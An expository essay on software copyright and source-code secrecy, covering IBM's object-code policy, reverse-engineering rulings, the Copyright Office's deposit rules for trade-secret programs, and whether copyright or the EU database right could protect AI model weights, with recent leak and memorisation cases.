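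The column also points to rivals such as Fujitsu, which built computers that could run IBM's software. IBM tried to limit this competition by controlling access to its interface specifications, the details other products need to work with its own. Source code would have revealed many of those details. The Justice Department had dropped its antitrust case against IBM in January 1982, which may have made the company less cautious, though the timing is only suggestive.

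Support costs probably mattered too. When a customer has rewritten part of an operating system and it crashes, IBM's engineers must first work out whose code caused the crash. The customer also has to redo its changes for each new release. The user exits in IBM's letter address this problem, and the SHARE report lists stopping modifications as one of IBM's two aims. IBM would have had this motive whatever copyright law covered.

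The dates are consistent with copyright having helped IBM close its source code, but they are not evidence that it was the main cause. The commercial motives are better documented, and they explain the difference between the mainframe programs and the PC.

### How one program can be copyrighted and secret

Even if copyright did not start the practice of withholding source code, it made the practice easier to continue. Gibson (2005) explains in *Once and Future Copyright* that an author must normally either keep a work private and earn nothing or sell it and let the public see it. Nobody can sell a novel without showing readers the words. Software is unusual because programmers do their creative work in source code but sell object code, so a company can earn money from a work whose text no customer ever reads.

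Copyright then matters mostly for a program's object code, which pirates can get, while trade secret law matters mostly for the source code, which stays with the developer. Gibson thinks this is backwards, because copyright ends up protecting a functional object while trade secret law, the law of industrial know-how, protects the creative writing.

Gibson's main complaint is that other programmers cannot see the parts of a program that copyright leaves free to use. These parts include the program's methods and any code dictated by efficiency or compatibility, which courts have also declined to protect, so more of a program is legally free than of a typical novel. Gibson answers the objection that publishing source code would encourage piracy by pointing out that a pirate needs only the object code, which is already on sale. He concedes that nobody can know how much new infringement would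 follow. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whom he cites, thought that keeping source code secret was worse than giving software less complete protection.

It is less clear that copyright ever guaranteed public access to the work. Under the 1976 Act, protection begins when the author fixes the work, so an unpublished diary has as much protection as a bestseller. The Supreme Court also noted in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) that its references to a quid pro quo typically appear in patent cases. Gibson describes how copyright usually works in practice. Making disclosure a condition of protection would require new legislation, which he proposes.

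Copyright and patent law aim to spread knowledge, while trade secrecy depends on withholding it. In *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, Katyal (2019) argues that the law has allowed, and even invited, software companies to use all three at once. A software patent does not require the owner to publish source code, and it may cover only one part of a program while the rest stays secret.

She also quotes Diane Zimmerman, another legal scholar, who says companies wanted copyright as well as secrecy in case courts refused to treat mass-market software as a trade secret. This account avoids the dating problem in Landley's because it concerns the legal protection companies wanted once they were already selling to a mass market.

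Katyal's explanation of secrecy is almost the opposite of Landley's. In her view, keeping source code secret was the safest choice because the boundaries of copyright and patent protection kept shifting. In 1978, when copyright in binaries was weak, a lawyer she quotes called trade secrecy "the most effective current means of protecting valuable computer software". Companies continued to prefer secrecy after copyright became strong, so it is hard to explain their preference by either the weakness or the strength of copyright.

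Secrecy also affects people who never bought the software. Katyal writes about defendants who cannot inspect the private programs that produce their risk scores, and Gibson writes about voters whose ballots are counted by a secret program. Some states passed laws on voting machines. California's required makers to let officials examine the source code and to place a copy in escrow with a third party. Gibson thought such measures were of limited use while the public could not see the code, and California allowed no more than three expert testers. Still, the state could demand access as a condition of using the machines, despite the makers' copyrights and trade secrets.

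### What reverse engineering could still reveal

Anyone who buys object code can study it. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, but copyright complicates it because a programmer makes copies of object code while translating it into readable form.

Phoenix avoided that complication in its 1984 version of the PC's BIOS by using a "clean room". One group of engineers studied IBM's program and described what each part did. Programmers who had never seen IBM's code then wrote a new program from the description. Since IBM had published the source code, the method served mainly to prove that Phoenix had not copied it, rather than to discover secrets.

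IBM argued in the 1980s that reverse engineering a program to find its interface information infringed copyright. Two US appeals courts took a different view in 1992. In *Atari v. Nintendo*, Atari wanted to make games for Nintendo's console, which had a program that locked out unauthorised cartridges. The court accepted that someone who lawfully holds a copy of a program may make the further copies needed to understand its ideas. Atari still lost because it had also obtained the source code from the Copyright Office by making a false statement.

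Accolade, another games company, did better in *Sega v. Accolade*. Its engineers bought a Sega console and three game cartridges, disassembled the object code and compared the results to find what the console required of a game. They wrote a manual describing these requirements without including Sega's code, and Accolade used it to write its own games. The Ninth Circuit held that disassembly is fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, when it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected elements and the person doing it has a legitimate reason to seek them.

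These rulings let buyers examine a program's code but did not require sellers to help them. Gibson calls decompilation difficult and often inaccurate, and it cannot recover the comments in which programmers explain their code, because the compiler leaves them out. He also doubts whether a student who decompiled a program just to learn from it would be protected. A licence can also prohibit decompilation, as IBM's did in 1983. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced a contract that prohibited reverse engineering.

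To settle a European competition case, IBM undertook in August 1984 to give competitors interface information for its System/370 mainframes, 18 months after announcing that it would withhold more source code. The European Community's 1991 software directive then created a general right for lawful users to decompile a program without the owner's consent if this is indispensable for making an independently written program work with it. The information needed for this must not already be readily available, and users may decompile only the necessary parts and may not use the results for other purposes. Unlike in the United States, a contract cannot remove this right.

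The rule helps people who write compatible software but does little for a buyer who wants to know whether a program is accurate or safe. The EU's Court of Justice went somewhat further in *Top System* (2021), holding that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works.

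## The Copyright Office's deposit rule for secret source code

To register a program under US copyright law, the owner must deposit a copy of at least part of its source code with the Copyright Office, where anyone may inspect it. This is the one disclosure duty that came with software copyright, and the Office relaxed it between 1983 and 1989.

### What an applicant deposits

Copyright exists without registration, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Deposit of Computer Programs and Other Works Containing Trade Secrets* (1983), a request for public comments, lists the benefits of registering. An owner could not sue for infringement until the Office had registered the work or refused to. Early registration also let the owner claim attorneys' fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. A certificate obtained within five years of publication created a presumption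 that the copyright was valid.

Applicants normally deposit complete copies of a work. For programs, the Copyright Office asked only for "identifying portions", the first and last 25 pages. It wanted these in source code because its examiners must decide whether a work contains original authorship. The deposit therefore included all of a program of up to 50 pages, but only 5% of a 1,000-page program.

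Under section 705(b) of the Copyright Act, deposits "shall be open to public inspection". The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets does not protect them, because Congress excluded copyright deposits from that Act. The criminal law against officials who reveal trade secrets does not prevent disclosure either, because it does not cover disclosures that another statute authorises. The Copyright Office concluded that disclosing deposits was "not only authorized, but mandated by law".

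Owners who wanted to keep all their source code secret could deposit object code instead. Examiners could not read object code, so the U.S. Copyright Office registered the program under its rule of doubt, taking the applicant's word that the code contained copyrightable authorship. In 1983 the Office described such a registration as made "for whatever it may be worth". According to the 2021 edition of *Deposits*, a chapter of the Office's manual for examiners, the certificate carries a note about the rule of doubt and may not earn the presumption of validity.

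### The inquiry of May 1983

The Office opened its inquiry on 23 May 1983, between IBM's object-code letter and the ruling in *Apple v. Franklin*. Software owners had been asking for the same treatment as "secure tests", such as bar examinations. The Office examined these tests and returned them, keeping only enough to identify them. A federal appeals court had upheld that practice in 1982, and software owners took the decision to mean that the Office could do something similar for software.

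The U.S. Copyright Office asked the public twelve questions. Some were about owners' worries, such as how serious industrial espionage was and whether more firms would register if the public could not see their deposits. Others were about the public's interest in disclosure, such as how the benefits of keeping trade secrets compared with those of a complete and open record, and how far people who would not disclose a substantial part of a work should enjoy the benefits of registering it. The Office also asked whether a defendant could properly defend against an infringement suit when the public record showed little or none of the work.

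Until the owner registers an unpublished work, outsiders cannot tell exactly what the owner claims. Before a lawsuit starts, a firm accused of copying secret code has no text to compare with its own.

The Copyright Office was mostly concerned with the reliability of its records and the Library of Congress's collections. None of the twelve questions addressed whether the public might need to see a program to judge its safety or accuracy. The deposit rule was a poor basis for that kind of disclosure from the start, because its purpose was to identify property.

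The Office also doubted that deposits revealed much in practice. It filed works in a few broad classes, so anyone who did not know a program's title, author or claimant might have to search for a long time. The Office asked whether this difficulty already protected trade secrets well enough.

### Forty-one responses and a proposal

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Claims to Copyright* (1986) summarises the 41 responses the Office received, nearly all from the computer industry. Most wanted special deposit procedures. The Association of American Publishers argued that Congress had never meant deposits to mark the limits of a copyright claim through public disclosure. Only two respondents favoured full disclosure. One thought owners should disclose in exchange for copyright protection, and the other thought they should choose between copyright and trade secrecy. Hersey had predicted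 in 1978 that firms would use both.

Many respondents suggested closing the deposits of secret programs to the public. The Office replied that this would clearly violate section 705(b). Since it could not restrict who saw a deposit, it looked instead at how much an owner had to deposit.

The Copyright Office was already granting exceptions through "special relief", a waiver of the normal requirements. So many software companies asked for it that the requests became a burden on examiners, who began offering three standard compromises to save time. The Office's manual listed these in 1985. On 30 September 1986, the Office proposed making them a regulation and adding a fourth option for short programs. It refused a general exemption for trade secrets. The only response from outside the computer industry had come from a maker of spare parts that wanted to limit inspection of technical drawings,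 and the Office did not act on it.

Some respondents said that the deposit rules discouraged registration. The Office estimated that it was registering more than 10,000 programs a year and concluded that the rules did not necessarily deter owners. That annual figure is far higher than the total for all the years before 1977, but it does not measure how many owners chose not to register.

The 1986 proposal would have added a requirement that applicants state how many lines their program contained. Two companies objected that the industry had no standard way to count lines. The Office checked a random sample of deposits, found no consistent numbering, and dropped the idea. A reader of the 50 deposited pages may therefore not know how long the full program is.

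### The rule of 1989

The final rule appeared on 31 March 1989 and took effect on 1 May. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Claims to Copyright* (1989), the owner of a program that contains trade secrets may deposit any one of the following:

- the first and last 25 pages of source code, with the secrets blocked out;
- the first and last 10 pages of source code, with nothing blocked out;
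- the first and last 25 pages of object code, plus at least 10 consecutive pages of source code with nothing blocked out;
- for a program of 25 pages or less, the whole source code with the secrets blocked out.

An owner who blocks out code must leave more visible than hidden, and the visible part must include "an appreciable amount of original computer code". The Office added the second condition because an applicant could meet the first and still hide everything important, for example by covering every instruction and leaving only the comments and scattered data. The Office declined to set a minimum amount and still decides case by case.

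Under the 2014 edition of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Deposits*, owners could even block out whole pages except for a vertical or diagonal strip of text, as long as the strip showed that the page contained copyrightable authorship. A reader could tell from the strip that somebody wrote a program, but probably not how it works. The same edition quotes a federal court in Massachusetts that in 1993 described the deposit of a secret program as a "symbolic filing".

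The Office also wrote the rule of doubt into the regulation, although many respondents objected, pointing out that federal courts were protecting object code. The Office answered that the courts had mostly done so under registrations based on source code. That answer fits *Apple v. Franklin* poorly, because most of the registrations in that case rested on object code. The Office's better argument was that it had a statutory duty to examine claims, and its examiners, unlike a judge with expert witnesses, could not find authorship in a text they could not read.

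Few applicants seem to have wanted the new protection. By the Office's count, over 90 per cent were still depositing the full 50 pages of source code with nothing blocked out, although the three standard compromises were already available on request. Most of the rest used one of those compromises.

This figure has more than one possible explanation. Many owners may have thought that 50 pages gave little away, particularly when the important parts of a long program were in the middle. Others may not have known about the alternatives. The figure also leaves out companies that never registered because they valued their secrets so much.

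Blocking out code also costs money. Stanford law and computer science students interviewed 40 people from across the software industry for *Revising the Requirements for Software Registration* (Devisme, Ewell and colleagues), a study for the Copyright Office. Interviewees complained that programmers write code in lines and files, not pages, and that engineers had to stop their work to convert the code into pages and mark the secrets.

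### When the owner does not redact

Capricorn Management Systems wrote a program called Supercede, which reviewed medical bills for car insurance claims. Its only customer was the insurer GEICO. GEICO chose another company's software for a nationwide system, and in 2015 Capricorn sued, alleging that GEICO had used its trade secrets to help build the replacement.

Judge Hurley (2020) rejected Capricorn's trade secret claim before trial. Capricorn had registered Supercede's modules with unredacted source code. According to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, a law firm's blog, Capricorn argued that it had deposited only portions of the code, from which nobody could run the program. The court answered that those portions contained the secrets Capricorn was claiming, and that Capricorn could have deposited fewer pages or blocked out the secrets.

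Capricorn might have lost even with a careful deposit. In *Capricorn Management Systems, Inc. v. Government Employees Insurance Co*, Judge Chin (2023), looking back on the ruling, noted that Capricorn had given GEICO access to Supercede years before the two signed a non-disclosure agreement. Capricorn had also listed what the software did without explaining which part was secret.

Other owners have argued that deposits stay secret because the Office limits access to them. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends reports that courts have consistently rejected this argument because the limits apply to copying, not inspection. The difficulty of finding a deposit, which the Office had raised in 1983, also seems to matter little. Capricorn lost protection because of what it had made available, regardless of whether GEICO had gone to look.

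A federal appeals court took the same approach to drawings in *Sysco Machinery v. DCS* on 9 July 2025. Sysco, a Taiwanese company, claimed trade secrets that included at least 23 technical drawings it had apparently deposited without redaction. *How Not to Plead a Trade Secrets Cause in the Fourth Circuit* (Schwimmer Legal, 2025) quotes the court's holding that any secrets in them were "extinguished". Sysco had not argued that it took any steps to keep the drawings confidential. The 1989 options cover only programs, so an owner of drawings has to ask for special relief. The Office left the maker of spare parts in roughly the same position in 1986.

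The deposit rule is less harsh than these cases make it look. It can destroy a trade secret only if the owner chooses to register and then fails to use an option described in the Office's published guidance.

### Compulsory deposit and the Valancourt case

Section 407 of the Copyright Act imposes a second deposit duty. The owner of copyright in a work published in the United States must give the Library of Congress two copies within three months of publication, whether or not the owner registers the work. The Office had exempted computer programs by 1983, so the duty has not been a source of secret code. But its recent history limits what Congress could demand from software companies without offering anything in exchange.

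Valancourt Books publishes rare and out-of-print fiction from its founder's home in Richmond, Virginia, and prints copies to order. In June 2018 the Copyright Office demanded a copy of each of 341 titles. If Valancourt refused, it could be fined up to $250 a title plus the retail price, and a further $2,500 for wilful or repeated failure to comply. Valancourt said it could not afford to comply and offered to sell the books at cost. The Office cut the list to 240 titles but still demanded copies, so Valancourt sued.

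On 29 August 2023, the appeals court in Washington held in *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* that the demand for deposit copies took the publisher's private property without compensation. Chief Judge Srinivasan (2023) wrote that the government may ask for property as part of a voluntary exchange. The publisher got nothing in return, however, because copyright is automatic and an author keeps it even after refusing to deposit.

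Under the first federal copyright law, in 1790, authors had to deposit a copy of their work to gain protection. Under the 1909 Act, they could lose protection if they ignored a demand for a copy. Congress removed that penalty in 1976, and in 1988 it stopped requiring a copyright notice on published works. By making copyright easier to get and keep, Congress unintentionally removed the justification for compulsory deposit.

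The government argued that a publisher could avoid the duty by giving up its copyright. Srinivasan replied that no statute, regulation or guidance described a free way to do that. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) disagreed with the decision but did not ask the Supreme Court to review it. Instead, the Copyright Office planned to accept electronic copies and tell publishers they could abandon their copyright for free.

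The decision covers only one publisher and physical copies, and the court left open whether a demand for electronic copies would also be a taking. It did contrast section 407 with registration, which gives the owner the right to sue and other advantages in return for the deposit. A law that required every software company to deposit its source code and gave nothing in return would be open to Valancourt's argument. Requiring more source code from companies that choose to register would be much easier to defend.

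### Making deposit a real disclosure duty

Gibson and Katyal both want copyright owners to disclose more source code than the deposit rule now requires. Gibson wants Congress to make disclosure a condition of copyright in software, which is close to what one of the two dissenting respondents told the Office in the 1980s. Katyal would strengthen the deposit duty as part of a wider effort to reduce secrecy about programs that affect people's rights.

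The Berne Convention, which the United States joined after the 1988 amendments, is an obstacle to Gibson's version because it forbids members to make copyright depend on "any formality". The ban protects only foreign works, so Congress could still impose the condition on American ones, just as it requires their owners to register before suing. But American software companies would object to publishing their code while foreign competitors could keep theirs secret.

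Leaving copyright automatic and asking applicants to deposit more at registration would be easier. The Copyright Act already lets the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, decide what applicants deposit, so the Register could probably require complete source code without new legislation.

Companies could respond to a stronger deposit rule by not registering. Devisme and colleagues found that some were already moving away from registration because they run their software on their own servers, so customers never receive a copy to pirate. Outsiders also have the least chance of studying these companies' code. A stronger rule would therefore work best on companies that sell copies, whose object code buyers can already reverse-engineer.

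Publishing the code would also end trade secret protection for it, which is the industry's main objection. Gibson's answer to the fear of piracy does not address this objection, because a competitor can learn a great deal about a program's methods from its source code. Gibson would accept that result, but a company that had relied on keeping its methods secret would lose something valuable.

Confidential deposit, like California's escrow of voting-machine code, would avoid much of the loss. The Copyright Office cannot offer it while section 705(b) keeps deposits open to inspection. Its examiners also check for authorship rather than faults, usually need no more than 15 minutes per application, and reject fewer than 3 per cent of software applications.

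### A deposit of model weights

Suppose a frontier developer tried to register its model's weights under the 50-page rule. Assume that a printed page holds 2,400 one-byte characters and that the model has a trillion two-byte weights.

- Deposit: 50 × 2,400 = 120,000 bytes, or 120 kilobytes
- Model: 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes
- Share deposited: 120,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000,000 = 0.00000006

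The deposit would show about 60,000 weights out of a trillion, or six in every hundred million. The actual share would be smaller, because the Office wants deposits that a person can read without a machine, and a weight printed as a decimal number takes more than two characters. By comparison, 50 pages of a 100,000-line program, at 50 lines a page, would show 2.5 per cent of it.

A bigger difficulty than the size of the sample is that an examiner could learn little from a sample of weights. An examiner who reads 50 pages of source code can see names, comments and a structure that somebody chose. From 50 pages of numbers such as 0.0127 and −0.0034, the examiner could not learn who trained the model, what it can do, or whether a person contributed anything creative, and the pages would be no more useful to a competitor.

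In 1983 the Office asked what an applicant should deposit if source code had never existed. The 1989 rule does not cover this case separately. The closest option is to deposit object code under the rule of doubt, which requires the applicant to state that the code contains copyrightable authorship. A developer could more easily register the program that trains the model, which does have source code, but 50 pages of that code would reveal little about how the trained model behaves.

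Asking for all the weights would not help the examiner either. At the Office's upload limit of 500 megabytes per file, the model would take up 4,000 unreadable files. A competitor who obtained them could run the model, so the developer would have given up its most valuable secret for a record from which the public could learn almost nothing.

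## Whether copyright covers model weights

As of mid-2026, no American court had directly decided whether copyright covers model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a legal guide whose US chapter is by the law firm Sidley Austin, considers protection unlikely because weights come from training and have no human author. Most of the reasoning in *Apple v. Franklin* would still favour a developer that claimed copyright in its weights.

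### The 1983 reasoning applied to weights

In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), Judge Sloviter held that the Copyright Act covers works that people perceive with a machine's help, so people's inability to read weights does not rule out protection. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, its 2025 report on training, the U.S. Copyright Office reasons that weights are fixed, as the Act requires, because they are lists of numbers that stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

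It is harder to say whether weights are a computer program, which the Act defines as "a set of statements or instructions" that a computer uses to bring about a result. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a 2024 post on the publisher's copyright blog, explains that a model typically consists of a short run file of ordinary code and a much larger file of weights. In the object code for the five-dollar delivery fee, the first two bytes were an instruction to add, and the third was the number 5. A weight file contains only numbers like that third byte, so it looks more like data than instructions.

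The distinction between programs and data is not very firm, though. A BASIC program was also data to Applesoft, the Apple program that translated it, yet copyright can cover a BASIC program. A developer could argue that the run file processes the weights in much the same way. The classification may not matter anyway, since a literary work can consist of numbers without being a program. If weights are only a collection of data, copyright would require someone to have selected or arranged them in an original way.

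Sloviter's merger test asked whether a programmer could write a different program that did the same job. Weights pass this test easily. Take a tiny network with the weights 3, 1, 2 and 5, which computes:

`output = 2 × max(0, 3x) + 5 × max(0, 1x)`

The `max` function replaces a negative number with zero. For x = 4, the output is 2 × 12 + 5 × 4 = 44. Now swap the two halves of the sum, so that the file reads 1, 3, 5, 2:

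`output = 5 × max(0, 1x) + 2 × max(0, 3x)`

The output is still 44, and the two files give the same answer for every other x. A layer with 1,000 such units can be ordered in 1,000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits. Training runs that start from different random numbers also usually end with different weights but similar behaviour.

The Kluwer post treats function as the hardest obstacle to copyright, because a weight can be expressed only as a number. The same is true of a single byte of Apple's code, but the Third Circuit compared whole programs. Many equivalent weight files are possible, but that helps a developer less than having alternatives helped Apple, whose programmers chose one way of reading a disk over others. Which weight file a developer gets depends largely on the random numbers at the start of training.

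### Numbers that nobody wrote

Every instruction in object code comes from the source code or from the compiler's rules for translating it. People write the training program too, but the weights are not a translation of it. If an engineer runs the delivery-fee training program on the orders of a shop that charges seven dollars, the second weight will settle near 7 instead of 5, although nobody has changed the program. The number comes from the orders, and the engineer may not know it until training ends.

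To hold that copyright covers model weights, a court would first have to find a human author. The Third Circuit's opinion in Apple v. Franklin (1983) offers little guidance on that question because nobody disputed that Apple's employees had written its programs.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The leading American case on human authorship is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He applied to register the picture, listing the machine as its only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023.

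The appeals court agreed on 18 March 2025. Judge Millett pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are people. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to a widow or widower, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. She did not treat any one of these provisions as a requirement for authorship, since married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when they could not own their copyrights. But she found that the Act as a whole treats machines as tools, citing its 1980 definition of a computer program.

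Millett also relied on CONTU's 1978 report, which compared a computer to a camera or a typewriter and found no reasonable basis for crediting it with authorship. CONTU's reason was that a computer does only what people direct it to do, which suggests that those people are the authors and gives AI developers some support.

A developer would also avoid Thaler's mistake by naming its engineers as the authors and claiming the copyright as their employer. Thaler had told the Office that his picture lacked traditional human authorship, and he argued too late that he was its author because he had made and used the machine. The court therefore did not decide that argument, which is close to the one a developer would make. Millett added that the human authorship requirement does not exclude works made with AI, as long as the author is a person who "created, operated, or used" the AI.

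The full appeals court refused to rehear the case on 12 May 2025. The Supreme Court declined to take it on 2 March 2026 (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026), as the Solicitor General had urged. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court remains free to consider human authorship in another case.

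The Copyright Office had addressed a closer question two months before the appeals court's ruling, in Part 2 of its AI report, which concerns what users generate with AI. It concluded that copyright protects an output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), a person can do this by creatively arranging or modifying the output, but not by writing prompts alone. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* describes one of the Office's examples, an AI picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or mention the human hand that appeared in the picture.

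An engineer who starts a training run controls even less of the detail than the person who prompted for a cat, because engineers don't choose the values of individual weights.

### The case for human authorship

The best argument for protecting weights is an analogy to photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde, that a photograph can have an author. The photographer had posed Wilde and chosen the costume and lighting, though he did not draw the image.

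Part 3 of the Copyright Office's report describes several comparable choices that developers make. The Pile, a well-known text collection, combines 22 smaller ones, including biomedical articles to help with medical uses and full-length books to help with storytelling. Some developers train a model on Wikipedia more often than on other sources. Meta increased the share of non-English text while training Llama 3, and Apple began with bulk web text before moving to higher-quality and licensed material. Later training adjusts how a model follows instructions and responds to people's preferences. Decisions about a chatbot's tone are arguably more expressive than anything in Apple's disk routines.

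In *Authors and Machines* (2018), the copyright scholars Ginsburg and Budiardjo offer a theory that fits this argument. They define authorship as conceiving and executing a work, and regard even advanced machines as "faithful agents" of the people who design or use them. On this view, it does not matter that a machine calculates the weights, as long as people conceived the result.

But in the same article, Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept that the contributions of designers and users may sometimes be too remote from the result for it to have an author. The Kluwer post suggests that they would probably treat model weights as such a case, because the result of training is often unpredictable and nobody can interpret it.

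The comparison with photography is weak because Wilde's pose is visible in the portrait, while nobody can look at a weight file and see the decision to show the model more of Wikipedia. The photographer could also reject a picture that did not match what he had in mind. Developers make many of their training choices to reduce the model's errors, and copyright does not protect a method for getting better results. An original selection of training documents may earn a thin copyright, according to Chambers, but it would cover the dataset rather than the weights.

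Most lawyers who have considered the question find the reply stronger, but the answer depends on how much control a court requires. A court would probably find an author if control over the model's general character were enough, but not if it required control over the values of the weights. The case for protection weakens as developers leave more of the choices about data and tuning to other AI models.

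### The EU database right

European developers may have another option. Under a 1996 EU directive, anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. The right does not require an author. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term, so retraining a model might renew it.

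The Kluwer post argues that weights could qualify as a database, but a database has to be a collection of independent materials that users can access individually. A single weight means nothing to a person and is useful only together with the others. The post relies on a 2015 ruling about topographical maps, in which the EU's Court of Justice took a broad view of what counts as a database. The court treated information taken from a map as independent if it had value for anyone interested in it. But the position of a church on a map is useful by itself, and it is hard to think of anyone who would want one weight out of a trillion.

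The second difficulty is that only some kinds of investment count. In a 2004 case between the British Horseracing Board and the bookmaker William Hill, the Court of Justice held that money spent collecting existing material counts, but money spent creating material does not. Training looks like creation. The post argues that training only organises information already in the data, so the cost goes into presenting it. That seems strained, because the number 0.9998 in the delivery-fee model was not in any of the shop's orders.

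A developer that called its weights a computer program in a copyright case might also weaken its claim to the database right, because the directive does not treat a program used to make or operate a database as part of the database.

The right is available only to people and companies based in the EU. It might help a French developer such as Mistral, but not an American one, and the United States has no equivalent.

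### The LLaMA leak

Meta has asserted copyright over leaked model weights, although no court has decided whether copyright covers them. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it sent takedown notices to websites. GitHub, the code-hosting site, removed a project containing a script for downloading the weights.

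These notices rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A copyright owner tells a website which material infringes its copyright. If the site removes the material promptly, it avoids liability for what its user posted. No judge reviews the claim before the material comes down. The user can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the owner sues.

Removing the script therefore did not establish that Meta had a copyright in the weights. To find out, Meta would have had to apply to register them and then sue someone. Meta did not get a court ruling on the question, and copies of the weights kept circulating. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

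How far a licence for model weights can be enforced also depends on whether copyright covers the weights. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes terms that limit commercial use, control redistribution or forbid customers from training a competing model. If copyright covers the weights, the owner can enforce limits on copying against anyone who copies them. If it does not, the licence is only a contract, and someone who gets the file from a third party may never have agreed to it.

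### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic's leak in 2026 involved source code, not weights. Anthropic distributed Claude Code, its tool for having Claude models write and edit software, in a compressed form that people find hard to read, much as IBM distributed object code. According to *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026), a new version on 31 March 2026 included a source map, a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. It revealed about 512,000 lines in 1,906 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

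Within hours, copies of the leaked code had appeared in more than 8,100 repositories, or project folders, on GitHub. Anthropic sent takedown notices, and GitHub complied. But one of the targets belonged to a network of copies linked to Anthropic's own public repository, so the notices also disabled thousands of repositories that did not contain the leaked code, and some of Anthropic's own material. Anthropic withdrew the overbroad notices. Some copies of the leaked code remained on services that ignore such requests.

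Anthropic's claim to copyright in the code was stronger than Meta's claim to copyright in weights, because people had certainly written some of the code, though how much was less clear. The Innovation Attorney notes that Anthropic's chief executive had implied that Claude did much of the work, and argues that under *Thaler* the parts Claude wrote without enough human creativity may have no copyright. The sender of a takedown notice must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, so a company that claims AI-written code may be taking a risk.

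*Thaler* does not settle this either. Thaler said that no human had contributed to his picture, while Anthropic's engineers gave instructions, reviewed the results and changed them. A court would have to decide which parts of the code reflect human choices, and few companies are likely to have records that would make this easy.

Nor could copyright stop programmers who had never seen the leaked code from writing their own version, as Phoenix had done with IBM's BIOS.

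If a court refused to protect code that Claude wrote to an engineer's instructions, it would be very unlikely to protect weights, over which engineers have less control. If it ruled that instructions and review were enough, developers would have a better argument for protecting weights, but not a decisive one, because engineers can't read and correct weights the way they can code.

### Whether weights contain other people's works

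Authors and musicians have also asked whether model weights contain copies of their works. If they do, copying the weights may infringe the copyrights in those works, even when the person copying them had no part in training the model.

AI companies have mostly denied that models store copies of the works they were trained on. In comments that the Copyright Office quotes in Part 3, Google said that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Others pointed to file sizes. The image model Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up about 80,000 gigabytes, or 20,000 times as much. The model therefore cannot contain the whole training set, but it could still contain parts of it.

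The Copyright Office found good evidence that some models store training examples in their weights. When prompted with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", an image model produced a portrait almost identical to one in its training data. Researchers also tested Llama 3 on the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After the first word, the model gave "green" a probability of 20 per cent and each remaining word more than 90 per cent. A model would be unlikely to predict such an odd sentence unless its weights stored it in some form.

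The Copyright Office concluded that copying weights infringes only if the weights have retained substantial protected expression from a particular work. It compared weights with a JPEG file, which stores a picture as numbers that a person cannot recognize as a picture. The Office's report is not binding on courts and exists only in a pre-publication version. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) reported that the report came out the day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and the day before the administration reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office.

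European courts have reached different results. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty sued the company behind Stable Diffusion in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in Britain, but it still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy. The High Court rejected that argument on 4 November 2025 because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

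A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and treated this as copying. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the German exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, did not protect OpenAI.

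The order is hard to comply with because nobody can simply delete a song from a trained model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer might have to filter the model's answers, buy a licence or retrain later versions. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026).

The same Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the AI music company Suno. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) names "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the songs involved. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found that the model had memorised the songs, and compared it to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some detail. The article describes the decision as directly contradicting the Getty ruling.

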